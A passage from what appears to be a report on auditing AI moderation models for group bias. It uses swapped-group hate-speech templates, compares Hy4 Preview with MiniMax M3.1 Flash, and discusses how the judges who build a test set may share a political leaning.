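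The models' stated reasons can help operators find such problems. Hy4 Preview, which had the largest gap, missed 30 of the templates when they were about women but recognised the same wording about other groups. In 22 of these cases, its explanations described the attack on women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but an operator can compare them across swapped pairs and rewrite an ambiguous rule.

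The test set still depends on human judges. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers judged each post and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.81), but they could still share a political leaning. An operator who tunes a policy to match such a test set should therefore recruit its judges from both parties.

Switching models may reduce the bias more than rewriting the policy. Given the same instructions, MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave verdicts that depended on which group was named for 0.9% of hateful templates, compared with 10.5% for Hy4 Preview. Operators should therefore run the party-swap test on several models before choosing one, and repeat it whenever the model or the policy changes.
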